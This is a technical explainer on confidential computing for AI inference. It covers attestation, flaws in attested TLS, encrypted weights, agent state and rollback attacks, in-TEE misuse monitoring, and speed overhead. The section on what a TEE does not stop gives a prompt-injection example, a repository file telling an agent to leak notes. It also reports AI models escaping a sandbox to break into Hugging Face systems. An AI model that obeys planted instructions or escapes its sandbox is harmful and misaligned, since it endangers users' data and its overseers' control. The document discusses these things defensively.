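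A nonce proves only that the evidence was recent when the broker checked it. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, which is why it adds no delay to each prompt. Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware stays the same after attestation, and they require the platform to block changes such as attaching another GPU while the CVM is running.

### Tying the GPU to the CVM

Even if all six lines pass, the key can still go to a different machine from the one the evidence describes. The link between the two chips is one weak point, because the GPU's report identifies the GPU but not the virtual machine using it.

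This matters less with an honest CVM, because its measured software requests the report from the GPU it is about to use. But an attacker who can forge the CPU's quote doesn't need an honest CVM. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article, explains how researchers exploited this in TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracts signing keys from processors. They took a valid report from a GPU they controlled and presented it as evidence for the GPU in the target system.

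*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a partial fix, in which software puts the GPU report and some details of the server into the quote's free field so that the Intel processor signs everything together. The field has only 64 bytes, so it presumably holds a hash of them. An operator then can't swap in a different GPU report after the quote is created. But the GPU still signs nothing about the CVM, so someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a quote around a borrowed GPU report. Kostal and colleagues' format has an optional entry for whether all the components are provably tied to one another, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". A cautious key owner would insist on "true", though the entry is only as reliable as the method the verifier uses to set it.

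Ordinary attestation also doesn't establish where the machine is. TEEs aren't designed to stop some physical attacks, so the customer may be relying on a guarded data centre to prevent them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the CVM's evidence to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that identifies the physical server. The customer could then check that all the evidence comes from one machine in a known data centre. This would make it harder to mix evidence from several machines, but the customer would still have to trust the data centre's owner to keep attackers away from the hardware.

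### Tying the evidence to the connection

The user also needs to know that the encrypted connection ends inside the CVM that produced the evidence. For this, many services use attested TLS, which adds attestation to an ordinary TLS connection. In 2026, researchers showed that a popular way of implementing attested TLS was weaker than its designers had thought.

Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI, is a good example because its developers published a detailed account. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the steps:

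1. The client opens a connection and sends a 64-byte nonce.

2. Software in the CVM creates a new key pair for the connection. It computes SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce), which is exactly 64 bytes long, and puts the result in the free field of the CPU's report.

3. The processor signs the report, and the software includes it in the server's TLS certificate.

4. The client recomputes the hash and checks the processor's signature and the measurements. If they pass, it finishes the handshake and starts sending data.

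This proves that a genuine CVM recently produced that public key, but not that the CVM is at the other end of the connection. In TLS 1.3, the certificate's key only signs the handshake, and the keys that encrypt the traffic come from a separate Diffie-Hellman exchange. An attacker with a copy of the certificate's private key could therefore run their own exchange with the client, sign it and attach the CVM's genuine evidence. The client would accept the connection, and the attacker could read every prompt. The attacker could also hide this from the user by forwarding the prompts to the real service and returning its answers.

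*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocol designs for attacks, to analyse seven ways of tying evidence to a TLS handshake, all of which failed. In one of them, which the paper attributes to Meta's AI service, the evidence contains the client's nonce but not the server's key, so an attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine machine and return that machine's evidence to the client without first stealing a key.

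Attestation evidence can be bound at three levels: to the Diffie-Hellman secret, to the keys that encrypt the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt the user's data. The third level is the one that matters to someone sending a prompt, but those keys don't exist until after the server has sent its evidence. Attestation inside the handshake can therefore reach the second level at most.

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD processors. It notes that an attacker must first extract the private key from the CVM, for instance through physical access or a side channel. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but point out that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the CVM. They concede that attestation adds no protection if the key leaks. Although Van Lare (2026) works for Anjuna, which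 sells an alternative, he is right to stress in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a protocol and left the hardware intact.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, by the flaw's discoverers (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), takes a darker view. It compares the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because the attack on Cocos AI requires a stolen key, and a hardware attack is one way to steal it. But an attacker could also get the key if a bug in the serving software leaks it, if someone outside the CVM supplied it in the first place, or if the CVM's random number generator is faulty and produces a key that can be guessed. These failures are more ordinary than breaking a chip, and attestation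 ought to limit the damage from them.

The discoverers prefer to fix this by attesting after the handshake. Once the client and server have set up the encrypted connection, the server produces evidence tied to the keys that connection is using. The client must wait until it has checked this evidence before sending any secrets. Privasys, another affected developer, moved two of its libraries to this method in September 2026. That month, the discoverers still considered Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast vulnerable.

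For operators who don't want to change their existing services' software, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TLSLatch, described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. It attests that the server's half of the current Diffie-Hellman exchange came from inside the CVM, and it blocks the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. A stolen certificate key is not enough to pass the check, because every connection has a new exchange. They tested TLSLatch on a CVM with a Hygon processor, so its performance on Intel and AMD machines is not yet known.

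Van Lare recommends attesting each CVM first, giving it a shared secret if it passes, and using that secret to set up the connection. This suits connections between two CVMs, but it's less obvious how it would work for a person with a laptop, who has no CVM to hold the secret. It also depends on the secret staying inside the CVM, much as the Cocos AI design depends on its key staying there.

Whichever method a service chooses, the client should still check whose server it has reached. In some protocols the attestation evidence replaces the usual TLS certificate, and *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that an attacker can then divert the client to a different server. If a hospital's chat service runs published software, anyone can rent a confidential machine and run the same software on it. That machine would produce genuine evidence even though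 it isn't the hospital's.

### What a hash is worth

The company in the example built the image itself, so it knows which program has the hash 5c1e…a907 in its policy. A user of somebody else's chat service doesn't know this, and can't tell from the hash alone whether the image keeps a copy of every prompt. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, another vendor's account, criticises TEE services that give users no way to find out what the virtual machine contains.

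Even when the source code is published, the user needs a way to connect it to the hash. Two people who compile the same source can get slightly different files, because compilers may include dates, folder names or other details of the machine. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the published code, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. Few users will do this, but one competent outsider is enough to discover a mismatch. Somebody also has to read the code, because a program can build reproducibly and still log prompts.

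If a provider doesn't want to publish its source, it can put the hash of every image it runs in a public transparency log, which nobody can edit or shorten without others noticing. The user's software then refuses to connect to any image that isn't in the log. This stops the provider from quietly giving one user a special image, because that image would also have to appear in the log, where auditors could ask to see it. Being in the log doesn't show that an image is harmless. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's own chips and has no tenant CVMs, combines hardware attestation with this kind of software transparency.

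None of this applies to the GPU's firmware, most of which is closed. NVIDIA's reference measurements show that a GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released, but outsiders can't compile that firmware and derive the hashes themselves. The developer in the forum thread asked whether there was a way to reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, and the reply didn't offer one.

### Who must still be trusted

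A customer whose checks all pass no longer has to trust the operator about what the machine is running, but still has to trust NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD, to have designed the chips properly and to protect the keys behind the certificates. Anyone who could use NVIDIA's certificate keys, through theft or a government order, could certify an emulated GPU as an H100. If they could also use the firmware signing keys, they could make a genuine H100 run firmware that leaks its memory. Revocation helps only after someone discovers that the keys have been misused.

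The customer also depends on online services. A customer who uses NVIDIA's remote verifier has to trust its answer, and an attacker who controlled that service could approve any machine. A local verifier avoids this, but as Gu and colleagues observed, it still contacts NVIDIA for reference measurements and revocation status. If those services are down, the customer has to choose between refusing to start and skipping a check. NVIDIA's configuration template allows a local cache, which would keep inference running through an outage, but a cached answer may predate a revocation. Customers outside the United States also depend on foreign companies for these services.

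Someone also has to run the key broker and write its policy. In the licensing example, the model's owner does this and has a strong incentive to do it carefully. But an ordinary user of a chat service relies on the app to check the evidence, and the app usually comes from the company that runs the service. If the app skips the check and displays a padlock anyway, the user can't easily tell.

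## How do services protect weights, user data and an agent's state in practice?

The same hardware and attestation checks can protect weights, prompts and agent state, but different parties hold the keys. A model owner encrypts its weights once and decides which machines may decrypt them. A user encrypts every new prompt. An agent that works for days also has files and notes that must survive a restart, which creates problems that a simple chat service doesn't have.

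### Weights on someone else's server

A company that wants to use a language model on private data usually has two options. It can call the model owner's API, which keeps the weights secret but sends the data to the owner. Or it can keep the data in-house by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but an owner who wants to keep its weights secret wouldn't let the company run its model this way. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for a third option, in which the owner delivers encrypted weights to the company's data centre, and the company decides which inputs go in, where the outputs go and what the system may log.

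NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows the owner to deliver weights as encrypted files inside the software image, on encrypted storage, or through a download service after the CVM has booted. In each case, the weights become readable only in the protected memory of the CPU and the GPU. Loading may also create readable temporary files, which stay in the CVM's temporary storage until the software removes them at shutdown.

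*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how envelope encryption keeps the key broker from having to handle the weights themselves. The owner encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one that stays in the broker. A CVM that has passed attestation sends the encrypted key to the broker, which decrypts it and returns it. For Llama-3-8B, the broker handles a few dozen bytes, while the 16 GB of encrypted weights stays on disks that the operator controls.

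In the hospital example, the medical company ran the broker on its own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare this with two alternatives. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider, or an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account there, could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the broker on the owner's machine removes that risk, but the owner must then build a secure key service and check attestation correctly. The strictest option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. The research organisation RAND recommends this for models that state-backed thieves might target. But a CVM loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so the key service must either keep running or store the key somewhere safe.

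The owner also has to withdraw approval from old images. Otherwise, an attacker who knows of a flaw in an approved image can start that image on genuine hardware, pass attestation, get the key and use the flaw to read the weights. Encryption does not protect plaintext copies stored elsewhere. Weights normally leave training as plaintext, so a forgotten backup in the owner's own storage may be the easiest copy to steal. A thief who gets only the encrypted file can keep it in the hope that the key leaks later.

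NVIDIA and Pattern Labs disagree about who may read the program that handles the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit it because it has access to everyone's secrets, and they recommend a generic loader that contains nothing secret about the model. Under NVIDIA's architecture, the model owner keeps exclusive control of its source code as well as its weights, so a hospital could verify the image's hash but still not know what the image does. The hospital has the server in its own building and could block the CVM's network access, but the CVM needs an encrypted connection to the owner's broker to get the key, and a malicious image could send patient records over that connection. The hospital would therefore want to cut the connection once the weights have loaded. This might suit the owner too, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service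 for especially risky models offline except when a machine needs to load them.

### What the large AI companies have deployed

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for six security measures, including trusted computing for AI accelerators. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove their identity cryptographically, and weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded. When the Pattern Labs paper came out a year later, Anthropic said it was "researching and building" such technology and gave the security of its weights as one of two main reasons.

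Both companies have since announced related products, but these don't establish that either keeps its best models' weights encrypted everywhere except on attested GPUs. In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced that companies could run Claude in their own data centres. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) explains that the customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the equipment. AWS says that Nitro v7, its security hardware, gives operators no access to the AI chips. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) reports that Amazon says the system meets Anthropic's security requirements.

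Enter.co's *Claude en centros de datos* says Nitro protects both Amazon's AI chips and NVIDIA's GPUs, so the launch isn't evidence that Claude's weights depend on NVIDIA's confidential mode. This arrangement also requires a lot of trust in AWS, which both designs the protection and operates the machines. OpenAI's models are coming to the same product.

In November 2026, OpenAI also began a closed alpha test of *Private Inference*, which uses confidential computing to protect customers' requests and the model's answers, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Only a small group of companies has access, and OpenAI hasn't given a date for a wider launch. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by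 mid-2027 at about 70%.

Google is the clearest example of a leading developer using NVIDIA's protection on customers' premises. NVIDIA says Google's Gemini models are in preview with confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs in Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers can install themselves. IT-Online, reporting the original plan, said Google would not be able to see the customer's prompts or fine-tuning data, and the customer would not be able to access the sensitive code in Gemini.

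A developer can also use the hardware to protect its weights without protecting users' prompts from the developer itself. NVIDIA documents such an arrangement for AI labs that run dedicated servers in someone else's data centre. The data centre's owner can't see inside the servers, but the arrangement relies on the lab's host software and administrators being trustworthy. A user of that lab's chatbot would still have to trust the lab's promises about how it handles prompts.

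### Following a prompt into the TEE

To keep the service itself from reading a prompt, the user has to encrypt it with a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE. In September 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault that works this way. Each customer gets dedicated servers that run Cohere's models.

When one of these servers boots, its CVM generates a key pair. The private key stays in the CVM's protected memory, and the public key goes into the free field of the attestation report. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* explains that the customer must call the model through a proxy, a small program that runs on the customer's own machines. The proxy fetches the public key and the evidence, checks them, and doesn't connect if a check fails. Otherwise, it encrypts the prompt with Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a standard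 that lets intermediaries forward a web request without being able to read it. Cohere's load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers, passes on the ciphertext. The CVM decrypts the prompt, sends it to the GPU over the encrypted channel, and encrypts the answer before returning it.

The checks differ by processor. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* says that on AMD machines the proxy sends a nonce and checks the CPU evidence itself, while NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes. The difference matters if the customer later has to convince an auditor, because an outside company signs the Intel token, while the customer's own proxy signs the record on AMD machines.

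Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, found it unclear at launch whether verification happened once at start-up or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy verifies the machine at the start of each session and again whenever it fetches a new key, and every answer comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

A large service needs many servers, and any of them should be able to answer any request. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* explains that a CVM shares its OHTTP keys with other CVMs that have passed attestation. An attacker who broke into one CVM could therefore use the shared key to read traffic meant for the others, including requests recorded earlier under that key. Cohere replaces the keys periodically, which limits how much traffic a stolen key could decrypt.

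The prompt therefore exists as plaintext on the customer's own machine, in the CVM and in GPU memory. Some information about it still leaks, including the model's name, the timing and size of requests, and measurements such as latency and throughput, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. Limiting who can read prompts doesn't determine whether the service keeps them after answering, but Cohere offers a setting called zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep prompts or answers.

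If the weights are also secret, attestation has to show the model owner where the weights are going and the user where the prompt is going before anything can run. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this mutual attestation. One CVM can provide the evidence for both parties, but each should check it against its own policy.

### Who can inspect the code, and who can change it

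Cohere writes the program that reads the prompts and describes the code in its documentation as open source and reproducibly built. But on launch day, Kerner reported that Cohere was still planning to open the full serving software, so a customer who relies on this should check that the published code covers everything in the image. Cohere's *Security Model* states that some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and the cloud provider remain closed.

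Cohere can also change the program. It publishes the approved measurements for each version as a signed release in a public repository, and the signature goes into a public transparency log. On AMD machines, the proxy downloads a release and installs it if the signature is valid. Cohere therefore can't replace the software secretly, but the customer's proxy may accept a new version before anyone outside Cohere has read its code. Cohere says it couldn't hand over prompts under a legal order because it has no plaintext. That is a good answer for past prompts, but a court might order Cohere to release a version that copies future ones. The protection would then depend on somebody noticing the change in the log.

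Privatemode, from the German company Edgeless Systems, also has the user run a proxy that checks the service and encrypts each prompt. Edgeless's documentation for the product under its earlier name, Continuum, describes an attestation service that sits between users and the machines running the model. The operator configures this service with a manifest, a file that specifies what it should accept. Edgeless is the operator of Privatemode, so it decides which software to approve. It advertises open source code, reproducible builds and transparency logs to let users check its decisions. It also uses open-weight models such as Llama, so outsiders can examine the model as well as the code around it, which is harder to offer when a model's weights are a trade secret.

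Montoya Laske writes for Edgeless in *What is Privatemode* that the design "keeps everyone else out—including us". Such a claim is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. Venice, another AI provider, offers encrypted prompts through a gateway that the company Phala runs inside an Intel CVM. For *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) wrote a proxy for Venice and tested what the service's attestation covers. The gateway forwards prompts to a router and then to a GPU machine, and it checks the next machine's evidence before connecting. But Bednar found that the gateway compiles its code when it boots, using files cached from earlier boots. He would have expected a fixed program with a measured hash. Users can therefore confirm that they are talking to a genuine CVM, but not exactly which code reads their prompts.

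Some of the largest private AI services, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute, don't use NVIDIA's GPUs. Google's service uses the company's own AI accelerators. In each case, one company controls the chip, the server software and the app on the user's phone, so it can turn on the checks for everybody without asking customers to install a proxy. But the user has fewer independent companies to fall back on if that company makes a mistake. OpenPCC, an open-source framework inspired by Apple's design, lets other organisations build something similar on their own infrastructure. It also makes requests unlinkable, so the service can't tell which ones came from the same person.

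### What a coding agent has to protect

A chat service can avoid many problems by not storing conversations. Tinfoil, another seller of confidential inference, advertises TEEs that keep no state between requests. An agent can't work this way because it needs a record of what it has done.

Suppose a company has a coding agent that runs Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 and works on the same software project for weeks. It holds a copy of the repository, an access token that lets it upload changes, and notes on past decisions. After reading 100,000 tokens of code and instructions, it has about 13 GB of KV cache.

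| Agent state | Where the plaintext sits | After a restart | What leaves the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | CVM memory | Comes back from encrypted disk, or from the code host | Uploaded changes, and any code that the agent quotes in a tool call |
| Access token | CVM memory | The CVM fetches it again from the key broker | The token itself, with every request to the code host |
| Long-term notes | CVM memory, and GPU memory when the model reads them | Come back from encrypted disk | Anything the agent repeats to an outside service |
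| KV cache | GPU memory, or CVM memory if the software moves it there | Usually gone, so the GPU repeats the prefill | Normally nothing in plaintext |

Software can keep a large KV cache by moving part of it from the GPU to the CVM, but this is slower. If the software writes the cache to disk, the cache needs as much protection as the prompt does.

Most data that leaves the TEE leaves through tools. If the agent searches the web for an error message, the search company can read the message, which may contain the name of an unreleased product. TLS encrypts the query in transit, but the tool's owner still receives it in plaintext. The operator can also see which services the agent contacts, how often, and roughly how much data it sends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a confidential service should protect data from storage, caches and outside tools. NHIMG, a trade site, warns that search systems,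 monitoring tools and later processing steps can expose the same content again.

A tool could run in its own TEE, and the agent's software could check its attestation before sending anything. This works for a database that the company runs itself, but public search engines and code hosts generally don't offer such attestation. Claude Managed Agents, which AWS introduced along with its on-premises service, uses more conventional access controls. According to Enter.co, the agents keep memory between sessions, their tools and code stay in the customer's AWS account, and AWS's permission system controls access. The customer then relies on AWS to enforce those permissions.

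The model doesn't need to see the access token, so a small program in the CVM can hold the token and attach it to approved requests. The model then can't print it in an answer. The company can also limit the token to one repository and make it expire after an hour.

### Restoring an agent without letting the operator turn back time

The agent's disk belongs to the operator, so the CVM has to encrypt everything before saving it. Sealing means encrypting data so that only approved software in a TEE can read it again. AMD's processors can derive a sealing key from a secret in the chip and the CVM's measurement. This needs no outside service, but the key won't work on another server and changes with every software update. An agent that runs for months will usually do better with a key from the company's broker, which can release it to any machine that meets the policy.

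Sealing keeps the operator from reading or altering the agent's notes, but not from restoring an old copy, which is called a rollback attack. Suppose version 41 of the notes records permission to upload changes straight to the live product. The company later withdraws the permission, and the agent records this in version 42. The operator then restarts the machine with version 41 on the disk. Version 41 is genuine, so it decrypts without an error, and the agent wrongly concludes that it still has permission. The counters that stop replayed messages between the CVM and the GPU can't prevent this, because they disappear when the session ends.

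The agent needs a record of the latest version in a place that the operator can't wind back. The company could run a small counter service next to its key broker, and the agent could use it like this:

1. The CVM encrypts version 42 and writes it to disk, leaving version 41 in place.

2. It sends the new file's hash to the counter service with the number 42. The service accepts a number only if it is one higher than the last.

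3. Once the service has confirmed, the agent may act on the new notes and delete the old file.

4. After a restart, the new CVM passes attestation, gets the sealing key, and asks the counter service for the latest hash. It includes a nonce, so the operator can't replay an old answer.

5. The CVM loads the file whose hash matches and rejects any other.

The order of the steps matters if the machine crashes halfway. If it crashes between steps 1 and 2, both files exist and the service still points to version 41, so the agent loses its latest change but can carry on. If the CVM updated the counter first and crashed before writing the file, the service would point to a file that doesn't exist.

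The operator could also start two copies of the agent from the same saved state. Both would pass attestation, and both might pay the same bill. The counter service can catch this, because only the first copy to save version 43 will succeed. But the second copy can do damage before it tries to save, so the agent should record each irreversible action before taking it. Each record requires a trip over the network, so the company has to decide which actions to record. It also has to keep the counter service running, since an agent that can't reach it can't safely restart.

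### Running the agent's code in confidential containers

Companies usually manage containers with Kubernetes, a program that starts and restarts them across many machines. It groups related containers into pods. On an ordinary server, the pods share the core of the host's operating system, and the host's administrator can look inside them.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own small CVM. NVIDIA builds on this with a minimal guest operating system, which leaves an intruder less to exploit. The CVM downloads and unpacks the container images itself, so the host never handles their contents unencrypted. Kubernetes can still decide where the pod runs and shut it down, but rules inside the CVM restrict what other requests the host can make. Developers don't have to rewrite their applications, which is a large part of the appeal.

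A coding agent adds a difficulty because it runs programs that it writes. The attestation covers the container image that the CVM started with, but not a test script that the agent writes later. If that script runs beside the agent, it may be able to read the access token and the sealing key.

The company can reduce this risk with two pods. The first holds the agent, its notes and its keys. The second has no keys and little or no network access. It gets a copy of the repository, runs the tests and returns the results. A faulty script then can't easily reach the secrets in the first pod, and the operator still can't read the code in either. NVIDIA's design leaves network connections to the application, so the pods have to set up their own encrypted channel and check each other's attestation evidence.

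### What a TEE does not stop

A TEE protects a program from the rest of the machine, but an agent can cause harm even when that protection holds. The most obvious route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, a file in the repository might contain instructions to post the company's notes to a web address. Attestation would still pass, because the approved software is running and the approved model is following the instructions in the file.

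A list of permitted network addresses helps keep an agent from leaking secrets, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against making such lists too permissive. But a secret may still leak through a permitted address. If the agent is allowed to write public comments on the code host, an attacker can inject an instruction to put the secret in one.

An agent can also misuse its access without any outside attacker. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* describes how two unreleased OpenAI models escaped the sandbox in an internal security test in 2026 and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A TEE around those models would not have stopped them, because it is built to keep outsiders from reading what is inside. It might have made the incident harder to follow, since the operator of a confidential machine can't inspect the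 agent's memory.

Answers can also contain secrets. If an agent keeps shared notes for a whole company, it may repeat one team's salary figures to another team, and the TEE will encrypt and deliver that answer even though the recipient shouldn't see it. The answer may then end up in the customer's own logs, which the TEE doesn't protect.

Even if the weights are encrypted, customers can still copy a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The copy won't have the same weights, but it may be good enough to compete with the original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include defences against this kind of extraction among the model owner's requirements.

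NVIDIA's on-premises design could make this sort of copying harder to notice, because the owner no longer sees the questions. The owner could build a limit on the number of answers into the measured image. The counter for that limit would need its own protection against rollback, or the customer could repeatedly restore an earlier value to get more answers.

### Unreadable prompts and monitoring for misuse

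An AI company that can't read prompts also can't easily see whether someone is using its model to plan a cyberattack. This became a commercial problem for Anthropic in 2026, when, with its Fable 5 model, it stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and began to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and deletes it at once will miss the pattern. Someone using a stolen password may also send requests that each look ordinary. These are reasons to keep data for some period, but Anthropic hasn't argued that it has to be 30 days.

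The customers had good reasons to object. Banks and law firms have rules about who may see certain documents, and if another company holds a copy, they need new contracts and must notify their own clients. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a large American utility cancelled a test of Fable because Anthropic wouldn't promise permanent zero retention. The defence company Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers with no outside connection. A monitoring rule is less effective if it drives cautious customers to models that aren't monitored.

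Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was in beta by November 2026. The logs stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's software scans them there. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert and its own staff investigate. 24.kg's *Собственное облако клиента. Новую систему защиты данных представила Anthropic*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic also receives a signal but not the data. Customers still have to keep the logs for 30 days.

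OpenAI has a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes automated checks across related requests, which send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of suspicious activity. OpenAI's staff can't read the content, but the company can use the signal to decide whether to act against the customer. The Indian Express points out that OpenAI has said little about false positives. A customer can appeal by sharing the relevant records, so a wrongly accused company may have to give up some privacy to clear its name.

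Neither description depends on a TEE. The customer's keys and access rules provide much of the protection, and the customer has to trust the AI company about what its scanning software reports. A monitor inside the TEE could let the customer check this. The CVM would run a second, smaller model that reads each prompt and answer, and the attestation would cover this monitor along with the rest of the image. The monitor could keep sealed logs to find patterns across sessions, with the rollback protection described above so that an operator couldn't erase earlier evidence. Only the monitor's signal would leave the CVM. OpenAI already offers Private Safety Processing and Private Inference in one package, so it may be heading towards something like this.

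If the monitor sends one of 16 codes every hour, it can transmit at most 4 bits an hour, or 96 bits a day. At that rate, copying out a 10,000-token prompt, which takes up 320,000 bits, would take about nine years. But a single bit is enough to report that an employee has mentioned a planned merger. The rules that decide when the monitor sends a code therefore matter more than the size limit, and the user would want to know them before trusting the monitor.

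Publishing the rules helps attackers as well, because they can run their own copy of the monitor and rewrite their prompts until it no longer flags them. The AI company could instead keep the monitor's weights secret and let independent auditors examine them. It would put a hash of the weights in a public log to show that the audited version is the one in use. Users would then have to trust the auditors. The company would also need to update the monitor often as attackers learn its weaknesses, and each update would need another audit.

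Someone also has to act on the alerts. A bank has a security team for this and wants to catch a thief who is using its password. But if the customer itself is doing the damage, alerting it won't help. The AI company then has to decide whether to cut off a paying client based on a code, without being able to see the activity that triggered it.

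## How much speed does confidential mode cost?

Published figures for the speed lost in confidential mode range from under 1% to about 40%, and a few are higher. Most are probably right for the hardware and software tested. The loss depends mainly on how often the CPU and GPU communicate while the model runs. Most serving software makes them communicate often, because this takes very little time when confidential mode is off.

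Part of the spread in reported overheads comes only from how they are calculated. Overhead is the share of throughput lost, or one minus confidential throughput divided by ordinary throughput. A server that generates 1,500 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 1,000 in confidential mode has lost 33%. Several studies instead report how much faster ordinary mode is, which is 50% in this example, and a careless reader could take that for a 50% loss.

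The detailed measurements on Blackwell all come from four companies with a commercial interest in showing that the slowdown is small once the software is well tuned. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference, and NVIDIA sells the chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) comes from Phala, and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) comes from Tinfoil. The four disagree with one another on several points, which makes their figures more useful.

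### Arithmetic on the GPU costs almost nothing

Yin and Wang ran a large matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell chip, and confidential mode slowed it by 0.2%. They then chained 96,000 multiplications so that the GPU could run them without input from the CPU. That took 7.03 seconds in ordinary mode and 7.04 in confidential mode. Such small differences are expected because the design leaves the GPU's own memory in plaintext. One test measured 9% lower memory bandwidth in confidential mode, which seems inconsistent with NVIDIA's claim that bandwidth is unchanged, but it was a single run.

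So the lost time must come from communication. Asad and Grunseid divide it into a fixed delay for every command the CPU sends to the GPU and a delay for every byte that GPUs send to each other. The second delay does not occur when a model runs on a single GPU.

### The cost of each command

Each decode step consists of many small GPU operations, and by default the CPU submits a separate command to start each one. In confidential mode, every command travels through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting a command on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

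The test ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on vLLM, a popular serving program. The GPU processed eight requests at once, so each step produced eight tokens.

1. In ordinary mode the server generated 1,772 tokens per second. Eight divided by 1,772 gives 4.51 milliseconds per step.

2. Each step needed about 185 submissions. At 12.25 extra microseconds each, they add about 2.3 milliseconds.

3. The confidential step should therefore take about 6.8 milliseconds, which works out at roughly 1,180 tokens per second.

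4. The measured figure was 1,179, a loss of 33%.

Asad and Grunseid worked backwards from the two throughputs to get the figure of 185, then reported that it equals the number of submissions vLLM makes per step. The match shows that their explanation is consistent, but it is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would be. They also found that encryption used only 0.5% of the CPU's time during decode, so a faster cipher wouldn't help much.

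Confidential mode adds a fixed amount of time to each step, so the relative slowdown is smaller when steps take longer. If an ordinary step took 15 milliseconds, the same 2.3 milliseconds would reduce throughput by 13%. Larger models and larger batches lengthen the step, which is the main reason so many studies find that overhead falls as the GPU gets busier.

The better remedy is to send fewer commands. NVIDIA's software can record a sequence of operations as a CUDA graph, which the CPU then replays with a single command. Asad and Grunseid built an artificial model with 181 operations per step to see how much this helps:

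| How the CPU submits the step | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 58% |
| One graph for the whole step | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 3% |

Real serving software rarely gets the speed loss down to 3%. vLLM breaks its graph at every attention layer, so Qwen3.5-9B still needed about 185 submissions with graphs on. Turning graphs off raised the speed loss on the same model from 33% to 48%.

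### The wait for each token

A second problem can slow inference just as much, even though it involves only a few bytes of data. At the end of every decode step, the CPU has to copy the chosen tokens from the GPU. In ordinary mode, it requests the copy and prepares the next step while the copy finishes. In confidential mode, the tokens have to pass through the staging buffer, and the request blocks the CPU until they arrive. Decrypting them takes almost no time, but the CPU can't launch the next step while it waits, so the GPU sits idle.

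Asad and Grunseid measured the speed loss with Qwen3-8B on SGLang, another serving program. The loss was 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64, so a heavier load didn't reduce it. At 64 requests, confidential mode lowered GPU utilisation from 74% to 57%.

Another test used Nemotron-3-Super-120B, whose design forces SGLang to finish each step before preparing the next, even in ordinary mode. Confidential mode therefore had no overlap to remove, and it slowed the model by only 1.7% to 2.8%.

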